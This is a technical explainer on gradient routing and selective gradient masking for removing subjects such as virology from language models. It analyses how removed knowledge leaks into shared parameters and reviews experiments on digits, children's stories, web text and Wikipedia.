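# Leakage of routed knowledge into shared parameters as language models grow

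## How knowledge is routed to chosen parameters, and what counts as leakage

Gradient routing is a way of training a neural network that lets the trainer choose which parameters each piece of training data can change. In language models, it is mainly used to remove knowledge of a subject, such as virology. The trainer directs what the model learns about virology into a small group of parameters, then deletes that group. The remaining parameters should hold little knowledge of virology, and the model should otherwise work as before. Leakage is the virology knowledge that ends up in the remaining parameters anyway. It is still unclear whether leakage shrinks or grows as models get larger, and the few relevant experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones.

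*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) combined routing with removable modules in a method called GRAM.

A running example is the fact that influenza viruses attach to a cell by binding to sialic acid, a sugar on the cell's surface. Suppose a model could learn this fact from three sources in its training text. The first is a virology paper that states the fact and that the developer's classifier correctly labels as virology. The second is an unlabeled newspaper story about the flu season that mentions the fact in passing. The third is a general biology textbook that never mentions the fact, but a good reader could guess it because the book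 explains that airway cells carry sialic acid and that viruses enter cells by binding to molecules on the surface.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first looks up each token in a table of embeddings to get a vector, which is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. It is the only channel between blocks, and all later blocks can read what an earlier block writes there.

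A block has two halves. The attention half moves information between positions in the text. Each of its several attention heads computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The head then compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and gathers the values of those that match. An output projection, a matrix usually written W_O, turns the gathered values into an addition to the residual stream.

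The other half, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. A matrix W₁ maps the residual stream to a larger set of hidden units, each of which responds to some pattern in the input. A second matrix W₂, the down-projection, maps the units' activity to a vector that is added back to the stream. The MLP computes φ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where x is the stream, φ is a simple nonlinear function, and b₁ and b₂ are bias vectors.

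The block is easy to split in two because each hidden unit has its own column of W₁ and row of W₂, and each head has its own query, key and value matrices and its own rows of W_O. A trainer can therefore assign whole units and heads to a subject. In their largest model, Shilov and colleagues gave biology one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each block. The embeddings, normalisation layers and output biases can't be divided this way, because all units and subjects share them.

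### Masking gradients by label

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, which is higher when the model assigned lower probability to the tokens that came next. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the output, and the optimiser then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size.

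In ordinary training, each document can update any of the model's parameters, so the fact about sialic acid ends up spread across many weights, each of which also carries unrelated knowledge. *Learn to be Unlearned* calls this parameter entanglement and treats it as a main reason removing knowledge from a finished model tends to damage its other knowledge.

Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask m that depends on the document's label, so the update becomes θ ← θ − η·m·∇L. For a paper labeled "virology", m is 1 on the designated parameters and 0 on the others. The forward pass is unchanged, so the whole network still helps to predict the paper, but the update changes only the designated parameters.

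Cloud and colleagues describe a more general method, which assigns a weight to every connection in the network's computation, separately for each data point, and multiplies the backward-flowing gradient by that weight. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. In practice they used mostly zeros and ones, on the outputs of a few layers. A zero stops the gradient from flowing back through that output, so it also changes what earlier layers learn. Shilov and colleagues instead compute all gradients normally and then zero those of the parameters they want to protect. The difference matters for leakage because target data can still update some parameters when the masks are on outputs.

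SGTM sorts the training text into three piles and treats each differently.

| Training text | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target domain | Whole model | Designated parameters only |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | All parameters |
| Labelled as safe to keep | Designated parameters at zero | Shared parameters only |

The case in the last row trains the shared parameters to work without the designated ones. After training, the developer ablates the designated parameters by setting them to zero or deleting them, and keeps the shared ones. In GRAM, the designated parameters are small extra MLPs beside the main MLP in each block, so ablation amounts to leaving a module switched off.

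### What a developer gains

Virology knowledge helps people make vaccines and could help others make weapons. A developer who releases one model to everyone must either give all users that knowledge or withhold it from all of them. With routing, a single training run can provide the full model for vetted laboratories and an ablated one for everyone else. Data filtering, the obvious alternative, leaves virology out of the training text, so the filtered model lacks that knowledge for every user. Providing five different combinations of knowledge by filtering takes five training runs, and Roland and colleagues estimate that GRAM reduces the training required in that setting by a factor of five.

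The other reason to route knowledge rather than filter data is that some labels are wrong. Nobody can read a training corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens, so developers rely on keyword lists and classifiers that take little compute. Shilov and colleagues report that one published filter for hazardous biology caught 98% of the hazardous text at a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Loosening the filter would keep more harmless biology but also let more virology through. When a filter misses the newspaper story, the whole model trains on it, and no separate set of parameters can be deleted afterwards. A routed model also trains on the story, but much of what it learns may end up in the parameters due for deletion.

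### Leakage, measured from a filtered model

Leakage is the target-domain knowledge in a routed model's shared parameters, after ablation, beyond what a filtered model has. The filtered model has the same design and was trained on the same retain data, but on no target data. Leakage has occurred if the ablated model has a lower loss on unseen virology text than the filtered model does.

Loss can be a misleading measure of leakage because ablation may harm the model in general. A damaged model predicts all text badly, including virology, and this can hide a leak. Researchers therefore compare models at equal loss on retain data, or repair the ablated model a little before testing it. A gap in loss also has no natural unit, so Shilov and colleagues convert it into an equivalent amount of target text, which is the basis of their leakage ratio.

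This literature uses a perfect filter as the standard, because it misses nothing and so has zero leakage by definition. It also treats the filters developers can actually build as a competitor to routing, and these leak in full whatever they miss.

There is good evidence that filtering training data leaves a model close to truly ignorant of what was removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed biology relevant to weapons. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about that biology, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The team saw no harm to unrelated abilities from the filtering.

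The zero point changes with model size, though. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training text of models between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could match their largest model's loss on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute when they removed individual tokens, and about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. Both gaps widened with model size. Roland and colleagues found the same trend and guess that a small model's progress on any subject is mostly progress in general language, which it can learn from other text, whereas a large model's progress depends more on the subject itself. So as models grow, a routed model has to fall further behind an ordinary one on the removed subject to match filtering.

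### Two ways in

Some leakage comes from text with correct labels. The virology paper updates the designated parameters, but it may also update joint parameters, which the trainer leaves open to target data and keeps after ablation. This is occasionally an oversight but often a choice. When Shilov and colleagues set out to remove Spanish from a bilingual model, they let both languages update the embeddings because many Spanish tokens hardly occur in English. Roland and colleagues go further and let labelled text update the whole shared core at random, half of the time in their experiments with real virology papers, because the full model then learns the subject better. A trainer can prevent this leakage by masking the updates from target data to every parameter outside the designated ones, but the full model is then worse at virology, which defeats part of the purpose.

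The newspaper story has no label, so no mask applies to it, and it may update every parameter in the network. Labels on whole documents also miss fragments inside them. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained on English pages that occasionally quoted a little French. Users could still get it to produce basic French. Better masks would not have helped, because masks apply only to labelled text.

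Once labelled text has specialised the designated parameters, unlabelled target text tends to update them too. This tendency, called absorption, might help. Cloud and colleagues suggested the mechanism. Labelled virology papers build features in the designated parameters, such as one that connects influenza with sialic acid. When the model later trains on the newspaper story, that feature is active and already predicts much of the sentence. Little error remains, so the gradient is small and the shared parameters learn less of the fact.

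For this to work, the designated parameters must take part in the forward pass while the model processes the story. Cloud and colleagues tested an alternative design, DEMix, in which separate expert modules handle separate subjects and only one is active at a time. Unlabelled target text went to the expert for ordinary text, and the effect disappeared. SGTM has a related weakness when a classifier confidently marks the newspaper story as safe. The story then falls under the third row of the table above, where the designated parameters are at zero and can't absorb anything. Leaving a doubtful document unlabelled is therefore safer than labelling it wrongly.

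The direct evidence for absorption is suggestive but not conclusive. Shilov and colleagues ran their bilingual model on Spanish and English test stories without masks and measured the size of the gradients relative to the size of the parameters. The Spanish stories produced their largest relative gradients in the parameters reserved for Spanish, but gradients in the shared parameters were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish. Because the reserved group is tiny, a large relative change there doesn't rule out substantial learning elsewhere. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, and Roland and colleagues still list the absorption account as unverified.

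### Three things that resemble leakage

An ablated model may produce the fact about sialic acid by inferring it from the textbook. The filtered model was trained on the same textbook and can make the same inference, so the definition of leakage subtracts this ability. Cloud and colleagues call such capabilities entangled and give a small demonstration with handwritten digits. A network trained only to compress images of the digits 0 to 4 produced codes from which a decoder could also reconstruct the digits 5 to 9. A model with zero leakage can therefore still produce some virology facts. It can also use virology information that a user pastes into the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models.

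Suppression is nearly the opposite case, because the knowledge is in the parameters but doesn't appear in the model's output. Much safety training after the fact seems to work this way, as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain. Shilov and colleagues compared their method, SGTM, with RMU, an unlearning technique that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal response to target text. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture that was half biology, the RMU model's biology loss had returned to that of a model that had never undergone unlearning. The SGTM model needed 350 steps to reach that loss, and two models trained on filtered data needed 325 and 350.

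Knowledge can leak into the shared parameters and also be suppressed, meaning that it is stored there but doesn't show in the model's output. If the shared parameters hold a duplicate copy of a fact that stays suppressed after ablation, the loss will understate the leak. The usual check is elicitation. Roland and colleagues fine-tune each ablated model on 512 passages of target text, about half a million tokens, and take the lowest loss it reaches.

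But a model fine-tuned on new virology papers after ablation will learn the fact about sialic acid even if nothing leaked, and so will a filtered model. Recovery is therefore a sign of leakage only if it is faster than a filtered model's recovery on the same fine-tuning data. Shilov and colleagues made one such comparison, using filtered models whose training they had stopped early so that all the models started out equally good at general text. The SGTM model's biology loss fell faster at first than that of the model with the lighter filter, and then the two curves merged. They take this to mean that routing had erased some of the biology only superficially, but a substantial part of it deeply enough to keep recovery slow.

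### Why size could cut either way

One argument is that leakage falls as models grow. A small network has to store more features than it has dimensions, so features of different subjects overlap (superposition), and a change meant for one subject disturbs others. A larger network has more room to keep virology separate from other subjects. It may also build sharper virology features in its designated parameters, so the shared parameters would have less to learn from the newspaper story.

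However, larger models learn more from each example. A small model may need to see the fact about sialic acid many times, while a large one could retain it from a single stray sentence. Shilov and colleagues open their paper with this concern, citing data poisoning experiments in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. The analogy is loose, because those experiments planted a behaviour rather than a body of knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that even poor classifiers could filter effectively given enough training compute, but they achieved this by lowering the threshold, which discarded more harmless text along with the medical text.

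Both expectations can be right. The amount leaked from the newspaper story is roughly the amount the model learns from it multiplied by the share of that learning that ends up in the shared parameters. Greater sample efficiency increases the amount learned, and better separation reduces the share. The leakage ratio compares the routed model with an ordinary model of the same size, which largely cancels the effect of sample efficiency because the ordinary model also learns more from each example. The ratio could therefore fall as models grow even while the amount of virology knowledge left in the model after ablation rises.

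## The first gradient routing experiments and the layers they left unmasked

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in a paper published in October 2024 and revised in November with more comparisons. They tried the method on handwritten digits, children's stories, web text and a small game. Every experiment left some parameters open to target data, and most tested what the network could still do afterwards, although the researchers didn't set out to measure leakage. Later work kept the idea but replaced the original masks with SGTM and GRAM.

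### How the masks work

Backpropagation works out the gradient at a node v of the network by adding up contributions from all the nodes u that use v's output. Cloud and colleagues multiply each contribution by the weight α on that connection:

g(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

Here g(v) is the gradient that reaches v.

The code replaces a layer's output a with m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a), where m is the mask and stop passes a value forward but blocks the gradient on the way back. The two terms add up to a, so the forward pass is unchanged. Only the first term carries a gradient, so the gradient is multiplied by m. A negative m reverses the gradient, so training makes the parameters that produce the output worse at predicting the text.

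A mask of this kind protects only parameters whose gradient has to pass through it. In the experiments on removing knowledge from language models, the masks were on the hidden units of the MLPs in the earlier blocks. A masked word has little or no effect on the columns of W₁ that feed the shared units, but it still updates W₂, which comes after the mask. It also updates the attention layers, the embeddings and all the later blocks, because gradients reach them through the residual stream.

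### Digits in two halves of a code

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Cloud and colleagues trained one to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Gradients from images of 0 to 4 flowed back only through the top 16 numbers, and gradients from images of 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. The earlier layers of the encoder were shared, since all ten digits trained them.

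To see what the bottom half of the code held, the team trained a separate decoder on that half alone, without letting this training change the code. Over 20 runs, this decoder's average error per pixel was 0.08 on digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 on digits 0 to 4, where it drew almost the same image whatever the digit. All ten digits could still be rebuilt from the full code with low error.

The masks produced this apparently perfect separation with help from a training penalty on large values in the code, which discouraged each half from responding to digits it didn't need to encode. When the team dropped the penalties and gave each group of digits its own main decoder, the bottom half was enough to rebuild digits 0 to 4 with an error of 0.09. An unpenalised autoencoder trained only on digits 5 to 9 rebuilt digits 0 to 4 with an error of 0.08, so the result comes from overlap between the two groups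 of digits rather than leakage. Adding a penalty only a third as strong as the routed network's raised that autoencoder's error on digits 0 to 4 to 0.27.

In one variant, all ten digits could update the bottom half of the code. Even with a much stronger penalty on that half, the error on digits 0 to 4 fell from 0.32 to 0.23, which means more information about them entered it. The error on digits 5 to 9 rose from 0.08 to 0.13. In a follow-up with a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, the two halves of the code specialised, but accuracy dropped significantly. Quick checks suggested that the routing caused the drop, not the penalty.

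### Children's stories without trees

The main language experiment used 400,000 simple stories written by a language model. The target domain was every story containing "tree", "forest" or "woodland", or one of their plurals, which came to about a fifth of the total. The model had 28 million parameters in eight blocks. Cloud and colleagues call the procedure "expand, route, ablate":

1. **Expand.** Add 64 hidden units to the MLP in each of the first five blocks.
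2. **Route.** Train from scratch on all stories, but mask the original units in those five blocks on words typical of the tree stories. The strength of the mask depends on how much more common the word is in tree stories than elsewhere. For "tree", m is −0.75, so the original units learn to predict it worse. For "bird" it works out at about 0.27, and for "the" it is 1, which is ordinary training.
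3. **Ablate.** Delete the added units and repair the damage by fine-tuning on 64 stories without trees, usually for no more than two steps.

Much of the network remained shared, because three of the eight blocks, all the attention layers and the embeddings had no masks. Most words in a tree story are also common in other stories, so most of a tree story's text trained the whole network almost normally. The team tried routing to attention heads, but ablating those heads harmed performance on retain data too much.

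In the first version of the paper, Cloud and colleagues report averages over 60 runs. After ablation and repair, the loss on tree stories was 1.91, against 1.47 for an ordinary model. On the other stories, which were the retain data, it was 1.67 against 1.59. This increase became negligible when tree stories made up no more than 5% of the training text. The same deletion in a control model without routing had almost no effect, so the harm came from the routing rather than from deleting units.

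The sample stories suggest that the high loss on tree stories came partly from ignorance of trees and partly from bad writing. Given an opening sentence about a big oak tree, a filtered model wrote grammatical stories but seemed to treat the tree as a person. In one story, the tree was named Bob and went to a shop to buy thread. The routed model wrote broken sentences, but they included birds and squirrels on a branch. It seems to have kept some knowledge of trees while its grammar suffered, though this evidence is anecdotal because the paper prints only two such stories per model.

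The losses on individual words fit this reading. Cloud and colleagues worried that negative masks had only trained the original units to lower the probability of "tree", which would raise the loss without removing any knowledge. In preliminary measurements, the routed model had a higher loss than a filtered model on words they hadn't routed, but a lower loss on words they had. That counts against their worry, but it is also a sign of leakage. The filtered model had never been trained on the word "tree", and the routed model still predicted the routed words better than the filtered model did, even after losing the units meant to hold them. The joint embeddings and output layer could be enough to explain this, since they had been trained on the word thousands of times.

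The team also retrained each model on 64 tree stories and recorded the lowest loss it reached on unseen ones. The October version of the paper describes the routed model as almost as hard to retrain as a filtered one. The November version is less favourable to routing. In it, Cloud and colleagues measure how far each method raised the loss above its own starting point, which corrects for the routed model being worse at all stories. With every tree story labelled, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing did only as well as the unlearning technique RMU, and retraining undid most of RMU's effect. So even with perfect labels, the shared parameters kept enough knowledge of tree stories to make relearning easier than for the filtered model. Applying RMU to the ablated model worked better than routing or RMU alone.

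Routing did better when labels were missing. The team hid the labels of a random share of the tree stories and trained on those stories as if they were ordinary. A developer using filtering would likewise train on the unlabelled tree stories, having discarded only the labelled ones. With 60% of the tree stories labelled, the loss after retraining was 1.53 for the routed model and 1.49 for the filtered one (both ± 0.02). General damage to the routed model could account for part of this small gap. But routing also beat filtering at every labelling rate below 100% in the November version, where the comparison starts from each method's own loss. That removes the effect of damage done during training, but not of any damage from the ablation itself.

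This was the first evidence of absorption in a language model, but it came from an easy case, because the unlabelled stories were a random sample and so closely resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as the newspaper story about the flu season, and features learned from virology papers may fit such documents less well.

### Why experts that don't run can't absorb

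Cloud and colleagues tested DEMix, the 2021 design with separate experts, on the same stories. They replaced every MLP with two expert MLPs, one for labelled tree stories and one for everything else, including the unlabelled tree stories. Each story used only one expert per layer, but all stories shared the attention layers and embeddings. After training, they deleted the tree experts and used the other experts for all text.

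Removing the experts meant for tree stories raised the loss on those stories, as intended, when the labels were complete. When any labels were missing, removing them lowered the loss, because the ordinary experts had trained on far more text, including some tree stories, and had become better at tree stories than the experts meant for them.

Absorption depends on the designated parameters taking part in the forward pass, and DEMix leaves the tree expert out of that pass for every unlabelled story. If such a story mentions a bird's nest in an oak, the tree expert can't reduce the error in predicting "nest", whatever it has learned about nests, and it receives no gradient to strengthen that learning. The ordinary expert is trained on the whole error, so it has to learn about nests itself.

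The result fits this explanation, but other differences between DEMix and routing could also have caused it. DEMix's tree experts are full-sized MLPs rather than 64 extra units, and they learn only from the tree stories, whereas the designated units in the routed model also learn from ordinary text. A cleaner test would keep the routed model as it is and switch off its designated units only on unlabelled stories. Shilov and colleagues later looked for absorption directly by measuring the size of the gradients.

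In a toy game, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid until it reached a diamond or a ghost, and the trainer could see which one it reached only in some games. Two experts processed each position, and a gate decided how to mix their outputs. When the outcome was visible, training updated the matching expert and taught the gate to prefer it. Otherwise, training updated both experts. The experts shared the final layer. With 5% of outcomes visible, the diamond expert on its own did about as well as other methods did with six times as many visible outcomes. However, it still walked onto the ghost when the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond.

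When the team fixed the gate at an equal mix, the experts began to specialise early in training, but on average the effect later faded. Both experts were always active in this version, as the designated and shared units are in a routed language model. Absorption may therefore require units to be active on unlabelled data, but that activity may not be enough to sustain it. Because an agent learning from rewards on a tiny grid is very different from a language model, this result is only a reason to check leakage late in training as well as early.

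### Virology from a list of 20 words

In the remaining language experiments, a few labelled words represented a whole subject. Cloud and colleagues trained a model of 303 million parameters on educational web pages and routed only the word "California". In 13 of the model's 20 blocks, the gradient for predicting that word could pass through only one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, and further down the list Schwarzenegger and almonds. Adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California. So related concepts do collect in the place where one labelled word is routed. But the team deleted nothing in this experiment and didn't test whether other dimensions also held knowledge of California.

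The largest model had 0.7 billion parameters and, again, 20 blocks. It trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages, plus roughly half of a collection of biology papers compiled for research on removing hazardous knowledge. The team chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "influenza", "RNA", "vaccine" and "cell", and routed them to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight blocks. On these tokens, the mask on the other units was almost zero.

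This left more of the model open to target data than the story experiment had. All attention layers, the embeddings and the last 12 blocks were joint, and the entire model was joint on any word outside the list. In a sentence about influenza viruses and sialic acid, "influenza" and "viruses" are on the list but "sialic" is not, so whatever the model learned from predicting "sialic" could go into any of its parameters.

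After deleting the 80 units in each block, the team repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web pages. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two of the biology papers and recorded its lowest loss on unseen biology papers.

| Text | Loss before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Biology papers, leaving out the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
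| Educational web pages | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Ablation alone raised the loss by 1.94 on web pages and by 1.69 on the biology papers, so it did slightly more harm to the text the model was supposed to keep. The biology papers fared worse only after the repair, when their loss ended 0.18 above its starting value, compared with 0.03 for the web pages. Leaving out the 20 routed tokens barely changed the 0.18 increase, so the ablation had done more than suppress those words.

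Cloud and colleagues call these results striking and take them to show that the model had lost its knowledge of virology, but the results are hard to interpret as a measure of leakage. The repair used about four million tokens of web pages, whereas the model had only two papers from which to relearn biology. Any damaged model might recover better on the kind of text used to repair it. For this experiment, the team does not report results for a control model with the same deletion but no routing, which would have shown how much of the 0.18 came from this imbalance, or for a filtered model, which would have shown how much knowledge of virology was left.

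### What these experiments can say about size

The virology model is 25 times as large as the story model, and Cloud and colleagues present it as evidence that the method scales. The result suggests that routing can specifically affect the target domain in a model of 0.7 billion parameters, even with very crude labels, but it doesn't show whether the larger model leaked more or less than the smaller one.

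The final figures can't be compared. The story model's loss on tree stories was 0.44 above an ordinary model's before it had relearned anything, while the virology model's loss on biology was 0.18 above its own starting point after retraining. Almost everything else changed along with size. Tree stories were a fifth of the story model's training text, while biology papers were a small addition to the virology model's. The masks covered five of the story model's eight blocks and eight of the virology model's 20. On the words most typical of the target domain, they reversed learning in the story model but only blocked it in the virology model. Knowledge of trees in children's stories is also much simpler than virology, and may be easier or harder to separate from other knowledge for reasons unrelated to model size.

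Repeating one of the experiments at several sizes would remove most of these differences, but not all. Cloud and colleagues found that results depended heavily on which words they routed, how many units they set aside and how strong they made the masks. Settings tuned on a small model may work badly on a large one, and the resulting leakage could then be mistaken for an effect of size. A convincing comparison would need the same training text and labels throughout, masks tuned with equal care at each size, and a model trained on filtered data at each size as a baseline for zero leakage.

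## Removing biology from a Wikipedia model: leakage through projections and attention

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, applies masks to parameters in every block rather than to layer outputs. By default, labelled target text can then update almost nothing outside the designated parameters. The team also trained versions with some of the masks removed, which shows what gets into the parameters left unmasked.

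### Four million parameters for biology

The largest model had 254 million parameters in 16 blocks and was trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Each block had one attention head and 64 hidden units designated for biology. The residual stream is 1,024 numbers wide, so the weights of these heads and units total about 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7% of the model.

Nearly all the other parameters are shared, and labelled biology text does not update them. They include the output biases and the embedding table, which doubles as the model's output layer. The exceptions are the normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream before each half of a block and which Shilov and colleagues treat as joint. These layers have about 68,000 parameters in a model of this design, which is little room for knowledge of biology. Their share of the model's parameters also falls as models get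 wider, because they grow in proportion to the width of the stream while the large matrices grow with its square.

The labels came from Wikipedia's classifier, which scores each article on 64 topics. The team kept only the highest-scoring topic for each article. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens, or about 137 million. The team labelled all the biology articles as target data and a random 10% of the other articles as retain data. The rest were unlabelled, so only about one token in eight received special treatment.

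Because the classifier gives each article only one topic, some biology will end up under other topics. If it puts the article on influenza under medicine, the article counts as non-biology no matter how much virology it contains. The article then has a 90% chance of being unlabelled, in which case the designated units are active and may absorb some of the virology. Otherwise, it trains only the shared parameters.

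In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained models with the same split on the same data. They also suspect that articles on neighbouring subjects contain unlabelled biology. In their models, SGTM slightly separated the internal representations of those articles from those of other non-biology articles, although training treated both groups alike. They kept the designated parameters, so their results don't measure how much biology would remain after ablation.

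### Why a stopped gradient still leaks

The original masks stop the gradient at the output of a shared unit. To see what this leaves open, write hᵢ for the activity of hidden unit i and Wᵢⱼ for the entries of W₂. Apart from the bias, the MLP's output is

yⱼ = Σᵢ hᵢWᵢⱼ

Let δⱼ = ∂L/∂yⱼ be the error signal that arrives at the output from later layers. The chain rule gives one gradient for the weights and another for the unit's activity:

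∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = hᵢδⱼ

∂L/∂hᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼδⱼ

Stopping the gradient at the unit sets ∂L/∂hᵢ to zero, so the column of W₁ that feeds the unit doesn't change. But the gradient for Wᵢⱼ, a weight in the unit's row of W₂, depends only on the error at the output and the unit's activity, which the forward pass computes as usual. That row therefore changes just as it would without a mask.

Suppose a shared unit responds to mentions of airway cells and has an activity of 2 while the model reads the virology paper. The model gives the next word, "sialic", too low a probability. The vector −δ then points in the direction in the residual stream that would raise this probability, and a training step of size η adds 2η times that vector to the unit's row of W₂. The unit still responds to the same words, but it now raises the probability of "sialic" whenever a text mentions airway cells. Because the unit is shared,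 this association remains after ablation.

Attention has the same weakness. Stopping the gradient at a shared head's output protects its query, key and value matrices, but the head's rows of W_O still change in proportion to the values it has gathered. The output biases change too, since their gradient is δ.

SGTM blocks this route by discarding the gradients of all shared parameters, including the shared rows of W₂ and W_O. The published code, safety-research's *Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM)*, does this between the backward pass and the optimiser's step.

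The AdamW optimiser keeps moving a weight for a while after its gradient becomes zero, because AdamW updates use an average of past gradients. For a shared weight, those past gradients came from unlabelled or retain text, so the movement adds no information from the labelled biology articles. Roland and colleagues use a separate optimiser for each group of parameters.

Masking parameters also helps the designated units learn. A unit in block 3 affects the prediction partly through shared units in later blocks. If the gradient stops at those shared units, the designated unit's update leaves out that part of its effect. With SGTM, the error passes through the shared units without changing them, so the designated unit can learn to use what they already compute. For example, it could learn to recognise an influenza virus and write a signal that later shared units already turn into the names of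 molecules.

### The route through the residual stream

This cooperation has a drawback, because shared units can learn from designated ones too. Write the residual stream that enters a shared layer as x = s + d, where s is what shared parameters have written and d is what designated parameters have written. Leaving normalisation aside, the gradient for the weight from position k of the stream to shared hidden unit i is

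xₖgᵢ = sₖgᵢ + dₖgᵢ

where gᵢ is the error signal at the unit's input. On unlabelled text no mask applies, and the term dₖgᵢ trains the shared unit to respond to what the designated units have written.

An unlabelled article on medicine might mention how influenza enters a cell. The designated units would respond to the virus and write their signal, and a later shared unit would learn to turn that signal into "sialic". Half of the association would then be stored in shared parameters. Better masks on the labelled articles wouldn't prevent this.

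Ablation removes the signal that the shared unit responds to. The model may then appear to have lost the fact but still relearn it quickly, because it only has to rebuild the signal. This follows from the arithmetic, but Shilov and colleagues didn't measure how far the shared layers of their Wikipedia model had adapted to respond to such signals.

The labelled retain articles partly counter leakage through this route. The designated parameters are set to zero on these articles, which makes d zero too, so a shared unit that relies on d makes errors that training then corrects. However, only a tenth of the non-biology articles are handled this way, and they mostly train the shared layers to work without the designated parameters on subjects other than biology. Setting the designated parameters to zero on all unlabelled text would close the route, but those parameters could then absorb nothing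 from that text.

Another option is to freeze the shared parameters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) does this in models of up to 32 billion parameters, by routing into adapters (small sets of parameters added to an already trained model). The frozen weights don't change, so they can't learn anything new, but the method also can't remove what they learned in their original training.

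### Converting losses into compute

The team compared the ablated model with two filtered ones. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so more of their training went to the remaining subjects.

Ablation can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to certain words, which would inflate its loss. To correct for this, the team added one number per vocabulary entry to each finished model and fitted these numbers on both biology and other text. They gave the other text 100 times the weight, so the correction could lower the loss on biology only where this did not raise the loss on the other text. They made the same correction to the filtered models.

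Equal differences in loss can stand for very different amounts of learning, because each further reduction takes more compute than the last. Shilov and colleagues therefore convert losses into a compute penalty. They trained ordinary models of 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters on unfiltered Wikipedia, with about 20 tokens per parameter, and estimated the compute C of each run as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each kind of test text they then fitted a curve

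ℓ = αC^(−β)

where ℓ is the loss and α and β are constants. If a model has loss ℓ, an ordinary model would need compute C* = (α/ℓ)^(1/β) to match it. The penalty is 1 − C*/C₀, where C₀ is the compute of the full baseline run. A penalty of 95% thus means that ordinary training would reach the same loss with 5% of the compute. The compute ratio that Roland and colleagues use expresses the same idea as the share of compute needed, so a penalty of 95% corresponds to a ratio of roughly 0.05.

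| Test text | SGTM after ablation | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The negative penalties reflect the filtered models' extra training on general subjects. Shilov and colleagues give SGTM's penalty on those subjects as 5% in one place and 6% in another.

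The ablated model did worse on biology than both filtered models, so by this comparison nothing leaked. But neither filtered model is a true baseline for having no biology knowledge, since both trained on whatever biology the classifier had missed. Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM absorbed some of this unlabelled biology into the designated parameters. That would explain why the ablated model knew less biology than the weakly filtered model, though both trained on the same medicine and chemistry articles, and still knew more about those two subjects than the strictly filtered model.

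The weak filter, which leaves the model with no biology articles to read, results in a 7% penalty on neighbouring subjects. SGTM's penalty is 38%, so its designated parameters may also have absorbed harmless medicine and chemistry, which ablation then deleted.

Damage from the ablation could also have raised the biology loss. The team checked for general damage by comparing models at equal loss on other text, and SGTM still had the higher biology loss. The increase was also spread over many words rather than caused by a few extreme failures. But neither check rules out damage specific to biology text. The shared layers had been trained to work without the designated units almost exclusively on non-biology articles. The ablated model also relearned biology quickly at first, which suggests that some of the removal was shallow.

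The gap between 99% and 96% is also somewhat uncertain. The smallest ordinary model used about 1.8% of the largest one's compute, so a loss equivalent to 1% of that compute lies outside the range of the fitted curve. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering removed most of the biology here. This experiment can't test their concern that frontier models could learn from the few documents a filter misses. They applied SGTM to only one model size on Wikipedia and used the three smaller models only to fit the curves.

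The result also held when the team repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare. At any given loss on other text, SGTM had a higher loss on the removed subject than either filter did.

### Leaving projections and attention open

To find out which masks matter, the team trained further versions on the biology task, all with one designated head and 64 designated units per block. The joint-projection version is SGTM without the masks on W₂, W_O and their biases, so biology text can update all of these parameters. The two matrices contain five twelfths of the weights in a block, or about 84 million parameters in this model. The joint-attention version also unmasks the query, key and value matrices of every head, including the designated one. This raises the unmasked share to two thirds and leaves only W₁ and its biases masked.

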